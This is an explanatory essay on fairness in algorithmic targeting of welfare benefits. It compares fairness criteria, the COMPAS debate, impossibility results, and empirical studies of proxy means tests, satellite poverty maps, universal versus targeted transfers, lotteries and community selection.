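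### One cutoff in two areas

Suppose a model estimates each household's probability of being poor in two areas of 1,000 households each. In the first, 600 households have a 60% chance of being poor and 400 have a 10% chance, so 400 are poor. In the second, 100 households have a 60% chance and 900 have a chance of about 4.4%, so 100 are poor. The model's estimates are accurate, and the programme selects every household with a probability of at least 50%.

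| | First area | Second area |
|---|---|---|
| Households selected | 600 | 100 |
| Poor households selected | 360 of 400 | 60 of 100 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 4% |

The programme misses 10% of poor households in the first area and 40% in the second, although it uses the same model and cutoff in both. In the first area, most poor households have traits that the model associates with poverty. In the second, 40 of the 100 poor households look like their better-off neighbours. Any cutoff between 10% and 60% would give the same result.

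The size of the gap depends on whether an evaluator measures it as a difference or a ratio. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) argues that ratios may suit the people affected better, because people judge their chances against those of other groups. If a budget cut left one grant for every ten selected households, allocated by lottery, recall would fall from 90% to 9% in the first area and from 60% to 6% in the second. The difference would shrink from 30 percentage points to 3, but a poor household in the first area would still be 1.5 times as likely to get a grant as one in the second.

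### Four criteria

Equal recall requires the programme to select the same share of poor households in each group. Equal precision requires the same share of selected households to be poor in each group. Calibration within groups means that, in every group, about 60% of the households given a 60% probability of being poor are poor, and likewise for other probabilities. Equal selection rates, which computer scientists call demographic parity, require the programme to select the same share of each group, however many of its members are poor. In the example, the single cutoff meets the criteria of equal precision and calibration but not equal recall or equal selection rates, since it selects 60% of one group and 10% of the other.

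Equal selection rates are hard to defend in a programme against poverty, because the second area would get as many grants as the first despite having a quarter as many poor households. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) points out that even a perfect model would fail this criterion if the groups differed in their true outcomes. An agency could also meet it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages matched. The criterion's one practical advantage is that outsiders can check it without knowing who is poor.

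Calibration is desirable, but calibrated scores can still exclude people who should qualify. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood and ignores their incomes and credit histories. The scores can be calibrated, yet the bank can still deny loans to creditworthy people in high-risk neighbourhoods. Similarly, a score based only on area would give every household in the first area 40% and every household in the second 10%, and both figures would be correct on average. With a 20% cutoff, everyone in the first area would receive the grant and all 100 poor households in the second would get nothing. A government with no other data might reasonably choose whole areas, but one that ignored household data it had would exclude poor people it could have found.

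### Why the criteria conflict

Much of the theory grew out of an American dispute about COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica reported in 2016 that it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its developers replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) shows how both could be true. If p is the share of a group that belongs to the target group, then

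false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × recall.

In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When the outcome being predicted is more common in one group than another and precision is the same for both, the groups must differ in recall, in the false positive rate, or in both.

In the two-area example, p is 40% in the first area and 10% in the second, so p ÷ (1 − p) is six times as large in the first. If precision and recall were both equal across the areas, the false positive rate would also have to be six times as high in the first. This is acceptable in a grant programme, because receiving a grant by mistake does not harm a better-off household. The equation therefore allows equal precision and equal recall together. The example cannot achieve both because the score does not distinguish between most households in the second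 area.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone applies a cutoff. Their theorem covers any trait. Applied to poverty, it concerns three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score for poor households in each group, and the same average score for households that are not poor. The score in the example is calibrated but fails the other two conditions. Poor households average 55% in the first area and 38% in the second, while other households average 30% and 7%.

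A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have the same poverty rate. The reason is that a calibrated group's scores add up to its number of poor households. If poor households have an average score of y and the others an average of x, then

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which rearranges to x ÷ (1 − y) = p ÷ (1 − p).

If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless the score is perfect, in which case y is 1 and x is 0 whatever the poverty rate. Kleinberg and his co-authors also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the two groups' poverty rates are nearly equal or the score is nearly perfect.

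Poverty rates nearly always differ between regions and types of family, and no proxy means test is close to perfect, so the conflict normally arises in benefit targeting. Caseworkers who assigned probabilities by judgement instead of using an algorithm would face it too. But the theorem is about average scores, and it does not prove that recall must differ at a particular cutoff.

### The argument over equal recall

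Hardt and his co-authors call equal recall "equal opportunity", meaning that people who qualify should have the same chance of being selected, whichever group they belong to. A perfect model always meets this standard, and a more accurate model can generally meet it more easily. They also argue that the standard shifts the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker, who then has a reason to collect better data. This works well for a bank, which loses money when it lends to the wrong people, but less well for a benefit with a fixed number of places, because the burden falls on other applicants instead of the agency.

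Corbett-Davies and Goel object that a group's error rates depend on how risk is distributed within it as well as on how the decision-maker treats its members. Suppose 300 more households with a 60% chance of being poor move into the second area, and the programme selects them all. Recall there rises from 60% to 86%, although nothing has changed for the households already there. A gap in recall alone therefore does not show that an agency has treated a group worse.

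Some researchers would rather apply one cutoff to the most accurate score available, even if that means including a trait such as sex. In one Florida county, fewer than half of the women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. The score ignored sex and so overstated women's risk. A proxy means test could similarly overestimate widows' living standards if it left out marital status and widows were poorer than married people in similar homes.

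Their argument for a single cutoff assumes that mistakes are equally harmful for everyone and that the agency can afford the better decision in each case. They accept that policymakers might put some groups first where resources are short. Most grant programmes are short of resources, so their argument weakens the case for equal recall but doesn't settle it. The 40 poor households that the programme misses in the second area need the money as much as those it finds.

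### What studies of targeting have found

Lighthouse Reports notes that few evaluations of proxy means tests compare error rates between groups. Outsiders often can't make this comparison themselves. Dietrich and colleagues identified ten public cash transfer programmes in East Africa that use such tests. Only five gave any information about their targeting method, and only one had published its full weights.

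The reconstruction of Kenya's health insurance model is an exception. Its exclusion errors were higher for poor households that had electricity, lived in richer counties, consisted mostly of women, or had a head who had finished secondary school. Each of these groups was less likely to be poor than its counterpart, so the pattern matches the two-area example. The model may still also mispredict consumption for mostly female households. To check, an evaluator would have to compare them with mostly male households that have the same predicted consumption and see whether one group is actually poorer.

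Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, compared urban and rural areas in ten countries. They trained a model on three quarters of the small regions in each country to predict average wealth from satellite images, and tested it on the rest. They then simulated programmes for the poorest fifth of regions.

| Regions that the programme chooses from | Recall across the ten countries |
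|---|---|
| Whole country | 54% to 71% |
| Rural regions only | 38% to 73% |
| Urban regions only | 46% to 65% |

The images are useful for telling towns from countryside, and towns are richer on average. They are less useful for telling a poor town from a rich one, so an accuracy figure for a whole country can mislead an agency that works only in cities.

National programmes also divided aid wrongly between town and country. In eight countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Peru, rural areas received 1 to 5 percentage points too little. A likely cause is regression towards the mean, which makes poor rural regions look richer than they are. In the Philippines and the United States, rural areas received 2 to 3 points too much, probably because the model predicted more wealth where buildings were dense and missed poor urban districts. These errors are small compared with the 29% to 46% of the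 poorest regions that the national programmes missed.

More accurate models don't necessarily close such gaps. Noriega Campero (2019), in *Human and artificial intelligence in decision systems for social development*, estimated that machine learning could extend social programmes to nearly a million more people in two Latin American countries on the same budgets. But both the existing rules and the new models created disparities between groups. Noriega Campero therefore proposed a tool that would let different public institutions set the fairness of targeting rules for themselves. Noriega Campero also has a professional stake in such systems, and describes in a later post putting similar algorithms into use in Colombia, Costa Rica, Panama and Honduras.

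GiveDirectly reports that the phone scores used for Novissi in Togo did not discriminate against vulnerable groups. But GiveDirectly helped run the programme, so it is not neutral, and a comparison among phone subscribers cannot detect harm to people without phones.

All these comparisons also depend on how households are labelled as poor. Dietrich and his co-authors define discrimination as a lower chance of benefiting for reasons unrelated to the targeting criteria. They give the example of household size, which a child cannot choose. In their Tanzanian data, recalled consumption made large families look poorer than diaries did. If an agency labelled households by recalled consumption and then equalised the share of poor households it selected across family sizes, it would give large families extra places to make up for "missed" households that were not poor.

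### What the remedies gain and who loses a place

The programme in the two-area example has 700 places. The next table shows what happens if it keeps this budget but changes the rule, drawing lots among households with the same probability.

| Rule | Places, first and second area | Recall, first area | Recall, second area | Poor households reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff | 600 and 100 | 90% | 60% | 420 |
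| Separate cutoffs for equal recall | 446 and 254 | 67% | 67% | 334 |
| Separate cutoffs for equal selection rates | 350 and 350 | 53% | 71% | 281 |
| One cutoff, better data on the second area | 560 and 140 | 84% | 84% | 420 |

To equalise recall with separate cutoffs, the agency moves 154 places from the first area to the second. Those places reached 93 poor households in the first area but reach only 7 in the second, where the households not already selected each have a 4.4% chance of being poor. The exchange is worthwhile only if helping a poor household in the second area counts at least 13.5 times as much as helping one in the first. Raising recall in the second area to 90% without taking places from the first would require 675 more grants, of which 645 would go to households that are not poor.

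A smaller programme can equalise recall without reaching fewer poor households. With 500 places, one cutoff and a lottery among the 700 households that pass it would give recall of about 64% in the first area and 43% in the second. If the agency instead gave each area as many places as it has poor households, 400 and 100, recall would be 60% in both. Either way, the programme would reach 300 poor households, because each selected household has a 60% chance of being poor.

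When a place moves from a household in one group to a household in another, the expected loss is the difference between their chances of being poor. If the last households admitted in one group have a 52% chance and the first ones refused in another have a 48% chance, moving 100 places means admitting about four fewer poor households. This may help explain why *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) found that adjusting selection after training made it much fairer without losing accuracy. The study covered programmes with limited resources in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. None of these was a cash benefit, so a welfare agency would have to repeat the test on its own data.

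Separate cutoffs also require the agency to know which group each applicant belongs to. Aiken and her co-authors divided aid between urban and rural areas in proportion to their shares of poor regions in the training data. The split came close to the correct one in every country when they knew which regions were urban, but it did not improve when they had to infer this from the same satellite images. They also tried shifting the predictions so that the urban and rural averages were right. This often helped, but it gave too much aid to rural areas in Mexico and could make the existing error worse in the Philippines and the United States.

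Separate models are a different remedy because they can change the ranking within a group. Each model can reflect what a trait such as having a tap indicates in its own area. But each is trained on fewer households, which is a serious drawback for small groups. Separate models also don't guarantee equal accuracy. In the Kenyan reconstruction, the urban model explained much more of the variation in consumption than the rural one.

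The last row of the table shows what better information could do. Suppose that extra questions pick out 50 of the 900 low-scoring households in the second area, and that 30 of these are poor. There are now 750 households with a 60% chance of being poor. A lottery among them for the 700 places gives recall of 84% in both areas, and the programme still reaches 420 poor households. Noriega Campero calls a related approach "active fairness", in which the decision-maker collects additional information adaptively. Collecting the information costs money, and 24 poor households in the first area still lose their grants to 24 poor households in the second.

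An agency can also train the model with a fairness constraint. Hardt and his co-authors show that if a score is the best possible estimate, adjusting the cutoffs afterwards gives the best rule that satisfies their criterion, so a constraint in training cannot improve on it. The main advantage of a constraint is that officials can decide without looking at an applicant's group. But the model must then favour the missed group through traits its members tend to have, such as a type of housing, and it will also favour other people with those traits. In Amsterdam, reweighting the training data by nationality narrowed one gap in a fraud score, but a wider gap for parents followed.

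Some ways of achieving equality help nobody. If the programme cancelled 200 grants in the first area and left the places empty, recall would be 60% in both areas, but 120 poor households would lose their money and none would gain. *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) recommends choosing the fairest rule only from among those under which no group could do better without another doing worse. This rules out leaving places empty but still permits the transfer of 154 places, so officials would have to decide how much loss to accept for the sake of equality.

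### What law and public opinion allow

Corbett-Davies and Goel wrote in 2018 that US courts look closely at any government decision explicitly based on race or sex, but can uphold one that serves a sufficiently important purpose. Separate cutoffs by race would therefore be legally risky, while ones for town and country would probably attract less scrutiny. Separate models may be easier to defend than separate cutoffs because their purpose is accuracy. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted risk scores that differed for men and women, partly for that reason.

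Separate cutoffs can be set without favouring any group. Kenya's official poverty line in 2021 was KSh3,947 a month in rural areas and KSh7,193 in urban ones. A grant programme that applied each line to predicted consumption would use different cutoffs in shillings to hold both areas to the same standard of need.

The public may accept some loss of efficiency. *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* (Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues, 2023) examines online advertisements for a service that helps Californians apply for food assistance. Advertising to Spanish speakers cost more per enrolment, so a campaign that maximised total enrolments brought in disproportionately few of them. The 1,532 Americans surveyed generally preferred fewer total enrolments if more Spanish speakers enrolled. The question was about advertising, which doesn't take a place away from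 anyone who applies. Support could be weaker for a rule that takes a grant from one identifiable poor family to give it to another, and weaker still at the exchange rate of 93 households for 7.

### Equally poor households treated differently

A programme with equal rates between groups can still treat two equally poor households differently, which violates what economists call horizontal equity. If two poor households are picked at random in the first area, there is an 18% chance that one has the grant and the other does not (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). In the second area the chance is 48%. Separate cutoffs that equalise recall at 67% make the chance 44% in both areas, so unequal treatment becomes slightly rarer in the second area and much more common in the first.

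The widow with an indoor tap got no grant, but an equally poor household that differed only in drawing its water from a well would have qualified. Corbett-Davies and Goel's rule, that people with similar estimated risk should receive similar treatment, permits this because the two estimates differ. Equal recall also permits it, as long as the programme misses widows no more often than other people. Hardt and his co-authors discuss an older proposal to require similar decisions for similar individuals, but note that similarity is hard to define. In poverty targeting, the obvious definition is based on how much people consume, which the agency doesn't know.

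These differences are systematic. When Lighthouse Reports compared poor Kenyan households while holding consumption constant, several traits used by the model were still associated with being wrongly classified as not poor. A household missed because of its traits will therefore be missed again whenever an agency uses the same model. If three programmes each found 60% of the poor, about 6% of poor households would miss out on all three if the errors were independent, compared with 40% if the programmes used the same score and cutoff.

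Programmes sometimes deliberately treat households with the same score differently. Mexico's Oportunidades set a higher cutoff for leaving the programme than for joining it, so that families did not lose their payments as soon as their lives improved. A family already in the programme could keep its grant while another with the same score was refused one. The rule protects recipients from small changes in their scores, but it disadvantages families who applied later or whom the programme missed the first time.

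## Better prediction, larger programmes or less targeting

Separate cutoffs and separate models only redistribute a programme's existing places. An agency with extra money could collect better data, serve more households or raise the grant. It could also pay everyone instead of trying to identify poor households. The best choice depends on what each option costs and how accurate the agency's model already is.

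### The prediction-access ratio

In 2024 the computer scientist Juan Carlos Perdomo proposed a way to compare better prediction with a larger programme. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, adapted it to programmes that look for the people in greatest need. Their prediction-access ratio is

gain in recall from serving slightly more people ÷ gain in recall from slightly better prediction.

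Suppose the step is one percentage point of the population in the first case and one percentage point of R-squared in the second. A ratio of 3 then means that the extra places raise recall three times as much as the better prediction. But these two steps rarely cost the same, so a ratio above 1 does not by itself tell a ministry what to buy. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues recommend expanding the programme if

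cost of the extra places ÷ cost of the better prediction < prediction-access ratio,

and improving the prediction otherwise.

To see how the ratio behaves, they assumed that actual and predicted welfare are jointly normal, as in the earlier calculations on regression towards the mean. If α is the share of people served and β the share in the target group, then

recall = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √R²) ÷ β.

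Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a point on the bell curve. Φ₂ is the probability that a person's predicted and actual welfare are both below their respective points, given that the two have a correlation of √R². The next table applies the formula to a programme for the poorest 25% of households, using the R-squared of 0.46 from the reconstructed model of rural Kenya.

| Share served | Recall | Gain from one more point of places | Gain from one more point of R-squared | Ratio |
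|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 2.9 points | 0.14 points | 21 |
| 25% | 59% | 1.5 points | 0.49 points | 3.2 |
| 50% | 86% | 0.7 points | 0.42 points | 1.7 |

The ratio is highest for the smallest programme. Its few places already go mostly to poor households, so ranking households more accurately would change little. Most poor households miss out because the programme has too few places.

Suppose the programme in the second row operates in a country of one million households and pays each recipient household $100 a year. Covering another 1% of households would add 10,000 grants, at $1 million a year. Improving prediction is better value than expanding the programme only if raising R-squared by one point costs less than about $320,000 a year.

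In this model the ratio is at least 1 whenever R-squared is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target group is between 3% and 50% of the population, and the programme has no more places than there are people in the target group. Most real programmes are in that range. The ratio can fall below 1 when prediction is very poor or almost perfect. With places for 25% of households and no information, recall is 25%. The first point of R-squared raises it to about 29%, while another point of places raises it only to 26%. At the other extreme, raising R-squared from 0.99 to 1 lifts recall from 95% to 100%, while another point of places adds two points. No proxy means test is close to that accurate, but a government with no data on its poor is at the low extreme.

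The ratio counts only recall, so it leaves out any harm from serving someone outside the target group. That is reasonable if a place is an interview with a caseworker, but less so if it is a grant. In the second row of the table, about 62% of the extra grants would go to households that are not poor.

### The test on German job seekers

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues tested the theory on German employment records covering 553,980 spells of unemployment. They trained an ensemble of decision trees on spells that began in 2010 and 2011 to predict how long each person would stay unemployed, and tested it on spells from 2015. The model's R-squared was only 0.15. The target group was the roughly 15% who were out of work for more than a year.

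An employment office that could give extra attention to 10% of job seekers would reach 28% of the target group, and one that could give it to 25% would reach 56%. To reach three quarters of the group, an office would have to serve about 40% of all job seekers, and only about 28% of those served would belong to the group. As in the theory, the ratio was highest when capacity was small. It stayed above 1 for larger programmes too, although the data did not follow bell curves.

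The simulation of better prediction shrank every error by the same proportion, but real improvements usually help some people more than others. A comparison of two actual models also suggests that complexity adds little. A decision tree small enough to fit on one sheet of paper found 1% to 8% fewer of the target group than the full model. An office could use the tree and add places to make up the difference.

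*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, which the same three researchers wrote with Emily Aiken, extends the comparison by calculating from real records how much good a programme would do at every combination of size and data. For Germany, the researchers sorted the available information into five groups, from basic demographics to employment histories. Most of the gain came from one group, people's past dealings with the employment agency. If each group cost as much as five more points of capacity, the agency should first buy the most informative data and then expand. That price was an illustration, because the real cost of linking the records depends on the institution.

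### Ethiopian cash transfers

The second case study is a simulated cash programme based on a 2015 survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households, about a third of them below a poverty line of $3 a day. The planner could fund more questionnaires at $13 each or more transfers at $100 a year each, both adjusted for local prices. Households without a questionnaire received the average score.

When the aim was to reach as many poor households as possible, paying another 1% of households helped far more than surveying another 1%. But a transfer cost about eight times as much as a questionnaire, which cancelled the advantage. A programme that surveyed 20% of households and paid 5%, which is roughly typical, was already dividing its money well. With a larger budget, it should expand both together.

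The researchers then changed the aim by counting an extra dollar as worth eight times as much to someone who consumes half as much, the same weighting used to compare phone scores with proxy means tests in Bangladesh. Under this aim, the same programme was spending too little on data, and a new programme should put much of its initial budget into questionnaires. The data and prices had not changed, so the choice of aim alone reversed the advice, and a ministry cannot know how much to spend on finding the poorest until it has decided how much more they matter.

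The best transfer size depended on the budget. With data on 20% of households and the second aim, large payments to few people did the most good when the budget was small. Above a certain budget, the best choice switched abruptly to smaller payments for many more people. The switch was no longer abrupt when the planner could also vary the amount of data.

These results are sensitive to cost. The simulation compared the cost of a questionnaire with a single year's transfer, but a registry can spread that cost over several programmes and years, although its answers become outdated. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* also notes that agencies do not always record what prediction costs them. Without that figure, an agency can calculate the prediction-access ratio but cannot act on it.

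### The case for targeting a fixed budget

A universal benefit is the largest possible expansion. It reaches everyone who can collect it, but the same budget provides much smaller payments. Hanna and Olken (2018), in *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers*, simulated universal and targeted programmes in Indonesia and Peru using household surveys and each country's proxy means test variables. They fitted the formulas on half of the households and tested them on the rest, keeping the budget equal to that of an existing cash programme. They then varied the cutoff to see which programme did the most good, using the same weighting as the Ethiopian simulation.

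| | Indonesia | Peru |
|---|---|---|
| Target group, share of population | 33% | 28% |
| Share of population paid in the best programme | 19% | 18% |
| Exclusion error | 58% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 7% | 6% |
| Precision | 74% | 74% |

Although the best programme in each country was small and missed more than half of its target group, it did more good than paying everyone because each recipient got more than five times as much. The general conclusion did not change when Hanna and Olken gave the poorest more or less weight. Dropping the test would save little money, since targeting costs 0.8% of the transfer budget in Indonesia and 1.7% in Peru.

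In a rich country, the government can pay everyone and recover the money from the better-off through income tax. This is harder in Indonesia and Peru, where about 88% and 79% of workers earn too little to pay income tax. A universal payment there would give most people the same net gain, whether they were destitute or fairly comfortable.

Hanna and Olken acknowledge several drawbacks of targeting that their calculation leaves out. Household incomes change between surveys, so real errors are probably larger. Targeting also treats similar people differently. When the false positive rate was between 30% and 40%, a household's outcome differed from that of others with nearly the same income about 20% of the time in Peru and 30% in Indonesia. A universal payment avoids this and is easier for people to check, because everyone knows they are entitled to it.

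### The case for a larger budget

In *Hit and Miss*, Kidd and Athias (2020) used household surveys to examine who received benefits in practice from 42 schemes in 25 low- and middle-income countries. The four universal schemes each missed less than 10% of their intended recipients, while the schemes and registries aimed at the poorest quarter or less missed between 44% and 97%. Exclusion errors generally fell as coverage rose, which Kidd and Athias take as a reason to support universal schemes. They accept that these cost more, and argue that poverty targeting makes sense only to those who want low taxes and low public spending.

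Some of the difference comes from how many places each scheme had, since a lottery for 3% of households would miss 97% of any target group. Kidd and Athias also did not compare schemes with equal budgets. Their evidence therefore does not contradict Hanna and Olken's simulations, in which the best programmes also missed most of the poor.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether the budget is fixed. In *Exclusion by design*, Kidd, Gelders and Bailey-Athias (2017) attribute targeting to a political preference for low spending. They quote a World Bank statement that governments seek better targeting more often to save money than to help the poor. Hanna and Olken concede that voters may support a larger budget if everyone benefits, and that universal payments become more attractive the more the budget grows with the number of recipients.

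The simulations give a rough idea of how much growth this would take. In the best Indonesian programme, 74% of the money went to the target group, compared with 33% of a universal payment. A universal budget would have to be about 2.2 times as large to give the target group as much in total, and about 2.7 times as large in Peru. To match the targeted programmes' payment per recipient, both budgets would have to grow more than fivefold.

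None of these studies measured whether budgets grow that much. Britain increased the Warm Home Discount's budget when it removed the cutoff, but billpayers fund the scheme through a levy that few poor countries could copy. The case for some targeting is strong when a ministry must spend a fixed sum this year. Over decades, the case depends on whether less targeting would win enough political support to increase budgets that much, which nobody has established.

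Targeting can also cause conflict, which the simulations do not include. Kidd and colleagues cite a study that found protests over who was selected in about 30% of villages when Indonesia introduced a cash programme with a proxy means test. They also cite a study that linked the programme to a 5.8% rise in crime.

### Benefits for everyone of a certain age

A government can also pay everyone in a category, such as children or older people. Officials then need a birth certificate rather than a prediction of consumption. Georgia's universal pension and Mongolia's child benefit each missed less than 2% of their intended recipients, according to Kidd and Athias. South Africa uses a simple means test to exclude better-off people rather than to find the poorest. Its old-age grant missed 8% of intended recipients and its child grant missed 13%.

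However, these rates count only people in the eligible category. A poor, childless couple aged 50 would get neither a pension nor a child benefit. If 40% of poor households had a member of pension age (an invented figure), a pension that reached 98% of those households would have a recall of about 39% among all poor households. Adding a child benefit would raise recall, but both schemes would also pay rich families.

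Narrowing the category can bring back the exclusion that categorical benefits are meant to avoid. Mexico offered a pension to people over 65 who had no other substantial state pension, and it missed 40% of them. A similar scheme in Vietnam for people over 80 missed 48%. The Mexican survey may not have recorded other pensions accurately, so part of the 40% could be due to errors in the data.

### Surveying only the uncertain cases

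An agency can save money by paying for detailed surveys only of households whose predicted poverty status is uncertain. In the hypothetical district of 1,000 households, officials could pay the 150 ranked poorest without further checks, measure the consumption of the next 350, and pay the 135 found to be poor. They would pay 285 grants and reach 240 of the 300 poor households, the same 80% recall as paying all 500 without checks. If each grant is $100 and each survey costs $49, as in Kyrgyzstan, the total is about $45,700 instead of $50,000. With grants of $50, the surveys would cost more than they saved.

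Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) developed a version of this idea in *Beyond Point Predictions* for choosing neighbourhoods from satellite images. Their model had an R-squared of 0.75, among the best for such models. When they set the poverty line at 20 points on a 100-point wealth index, the model still misclassified 20% of the neighbourhoods below the line as being above it.

Their method, SAFE (Screen And Follow up with Error control), starts with the largest share of eligible neighbourhoods that the government is willing to miss, for example 5%. The researchers test the model on surveyed neighbourhoods that were not used to train it, and widen its margin of error until it would wrongly rule out no more than that share. The programme gives nothing to neighbourhoods that the model confidently places above the line, pays those it confidently places below, and surveys the rest. A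 second margin determines how many to survey, and SAFE sets it to maximise the aid that each eligible neighbourhood receives.

In simulations for 17 African countries, SAFE delivered more aid per eligible neighbourhood on average than either surveying or paying every neighbourhood, whatever exclusion rate the government allowed. The test favoured methods that save on surveys, because the budget was only enough to survey every neighbourhood once. SAFE's advantage over surveying every neighbourhood would be smaller with a much larger budget.

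SAFE lets a government choose a minimum recall in advance and pay for the surveys needed to reach it. But the guarantee is an average across neighbourhoods, so recall could still be much lower in one region or type of settlement. The guarantee also holds only if the surveyed neighbourhoods resemble those where the programme operates, so Pettersson and colleagues recommend a small, recent survey in each region. SAFE also can't find poor families in richer neighbourhoods, because it selects whole neighbourhoods.

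### Lotteries near the cutoff

Kidd and colleagues report that people in several countries experience proxy means tests as a kind of lottery. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue for using actual lotteries. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who held that someone with a slightly weaker claim to a scarce good should have a slightly smaller chance of getting it, rather than none. They add that predictions are uncertain, so the same people can be excluded under a strict ranking every time because of the same mistake.

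One objection to Broome's view is that it seems wrong to hold a draw for a medicine between a patient who would die without it and one who would lose a finger. Jain and colleagues therefore also propose a partial lottery, which guarantees places to those with the strongest claims and draws lots only among people near the cutoff.

One test of a partial lottery used Swiss records of unemployed people, with places for 25% of them. Half of the places went to the people with the highest predicted risk of long-term unemployment. A weighted lottery allocated the other half among the 25% of people closest to the cutoff. Precision was about 63% without a lottery and fell by only 0.8% with one. With a fixed number of places, recall falls in the same proportion.

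How much a lottery reduces recall depends on how well the score separates people near the cutoff. Suppose the hypothetical district guarantees places to the first 150 households and draws lots for another 150 places among the next 350. The share of poor households that receive the grant in any one year falls from 60% to about 54%. But if officials hold a new draw each year, the share that never receive it in three years falls from 40% to about 28%. More poor households get some help, though many can't rely on it from one year to the next.

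A lottery lowers precision less if it is limited to people whom the model selects inconsistently. Jain and colleagues retrained their models 11 times on random halves of the data. People whom every version selected got a place, and the others had a chance in proportion to how many versions selected them. With one type of model, this method allocated 32% of the places by lottery and lowered precision from 64.3% to 64.1%.

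### Payments that taper

A programme can reduce the payment gradually as predicted consumption rises, instead of paying a full grant below the cutoff and nothing above it. For example, it might pay half the difference between $60 and a household's predicted monthly consumption per head. Someone predicted to live on $20 would get $20. The widow, with a prediction of $54, would get $3 instead of nothing. Households predicted to live on $39.90 and $40.10 would get almost the same amount.

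A taper raises recall if any payment counts as inclusion, but with a fixed budget it leaves less for the poorest people. It also works like a tax, because the benefit shrinks as a family becomes better off. Under a proxy means test, the family loses money when its recorded traits improve, for example when it installs a tap. Hanna and Olken note that most developing countries pay every recipient of a programme the same amount, partly because flat payments are easier to explain. Indonesia gets some of the effect of a taper by using different cutoffs for different programmes. Its main conditional cash transfer is for roughly the poorest 7% to 10% of households, and its subsidised health insurance is for the poorest 40%.

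The formula that sets payments can matter as much as the model that predicts poverty. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* compares two formulas in simulations for nine African countries. The first treats each household's predicted shortfall from the poverty line as exact, so it gives the most to the households predicted to be poorest, including some whose predictions are low only by chance. The second estimates each household's average shortfall given how unreliable its prediction is, which spreads the money more widely. With the same predictions and budget, the second formula reached about 1.8 times as many poor people.

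Its effect on poverty was smaller. It achieved the same reduction in the average shortfall with 6.7% less spending. A typical programme might gain less than either figure, because few programmes base their payments on the predicted shortfall. The simulations also compared the formulas with a planner who knew everyone's consumption. The first formula achieved 14.6% of what that planner could, on a measure that gives most weight to the largest shortfalls. Switching to a machine-learning model raised this to 20.7%, but keeping the ordinary regression and changing the formula raised it to 24.5%.

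### Selection by neighbours

Residents may know things about one another that no questionnaire records. In *Targeting the Poor* (2012), Alatas and colleagues compared proxy means tests with community selection in an experiment across 640 Indonesian villages. The communities were somewhat worse at identifying people with low consumption, but residents were more satisfied with the results. Villagers seemed to have a different idea of who was poor, and capture by local elites did not explain their lower accuracy. In the Bangladeshi comparison, neighbourhood meetings did only slightly better than a lottery.

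National schemes vary much more. Kidd and Athias found an exclusion error of 49% for Vietnam's list of poor households, 81% for Ethiopia's main rural safety net and 95% for a programme in Rwanda. Choosing the same number of recipients at random would have missed about 89%, 88% and 97% respectively, so Vietnam's list was far better than chance and the Rwandan selection hardly better.

Community selection needs less data collection than a proxy means test, but it takes up residents' time and can give the most influential people too much say. The most destitute are often easy to identify unless their neighbours shun them, but choosing among the many households with similar incomes is more arbitrary. If each village must select the same share of its residents, poor villages get too few places. An agency could correct that with regional poverty estimates, which Togo used to choose the poorest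 cantons before selecting individuals.

### Whether the poorest gain most

All of these designs assume that the best recipients are the people with the least. In western Kenya, GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to every household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, used data on 4,749 eligible households to predict, from traits like those in a proxy means test, how poor each household would be without the money and how much the money would raise its consumption, assets and income.

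The half of households predicted to be poorest partly overlapped with the half predicted to gain most from the grant. Consumption per head was 45% lower in the poorest half, but the grant raised household consumption 64% more in the half predicted to gain most. Households that gained more in consumption also tended to gain more in assets and income. Larger households gained more, possibly because they could spare someone to start a business. Those that gained most were also more likely to have applied for a loan, which suggests that a lack of credit had held them back.

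Haushofer and colleagues concluded that selecting only the poorest was generally not the best policy, even for a planner who strongly favours redistribution. The version of their paper published in 2025 makes an exception for planners with "extremely redistributive" preferences.

On the group averages, the poorest half is the better choice if an extra dollar of consumption is worth more than 1.64 times as much to them. It is worth about 1.8 times as much if a dollar's value is inversely proportional to consumption, and about six times as much under the steeper weighting in Hanna and Olken's simulations. This calculation is cruder than a household-by-household one, but it suggests that a government using the steeper weighting should still favour the poorest.

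The result also depends on which outcome is measured. There was some evidence that poorer households gained more on an index of food security, though this may be because the same payment has to feed more people in a large household. Every household in the study had a thatched roof, so the comparison was among families already poorer than their neighbours and does not support giving the money to the rich.

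The grant was a single large sum that families could invest, so small monthly payments for food might have a different pattern of effects. Haushofer and colleagues also cite a study of cash transfers in Niger that found no trade-off between need and impact. They suggest that a government could give cash to the people who would gain most and use other programmes to remove what prevents the poorest from benefiting.

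## What the law requires of these systems

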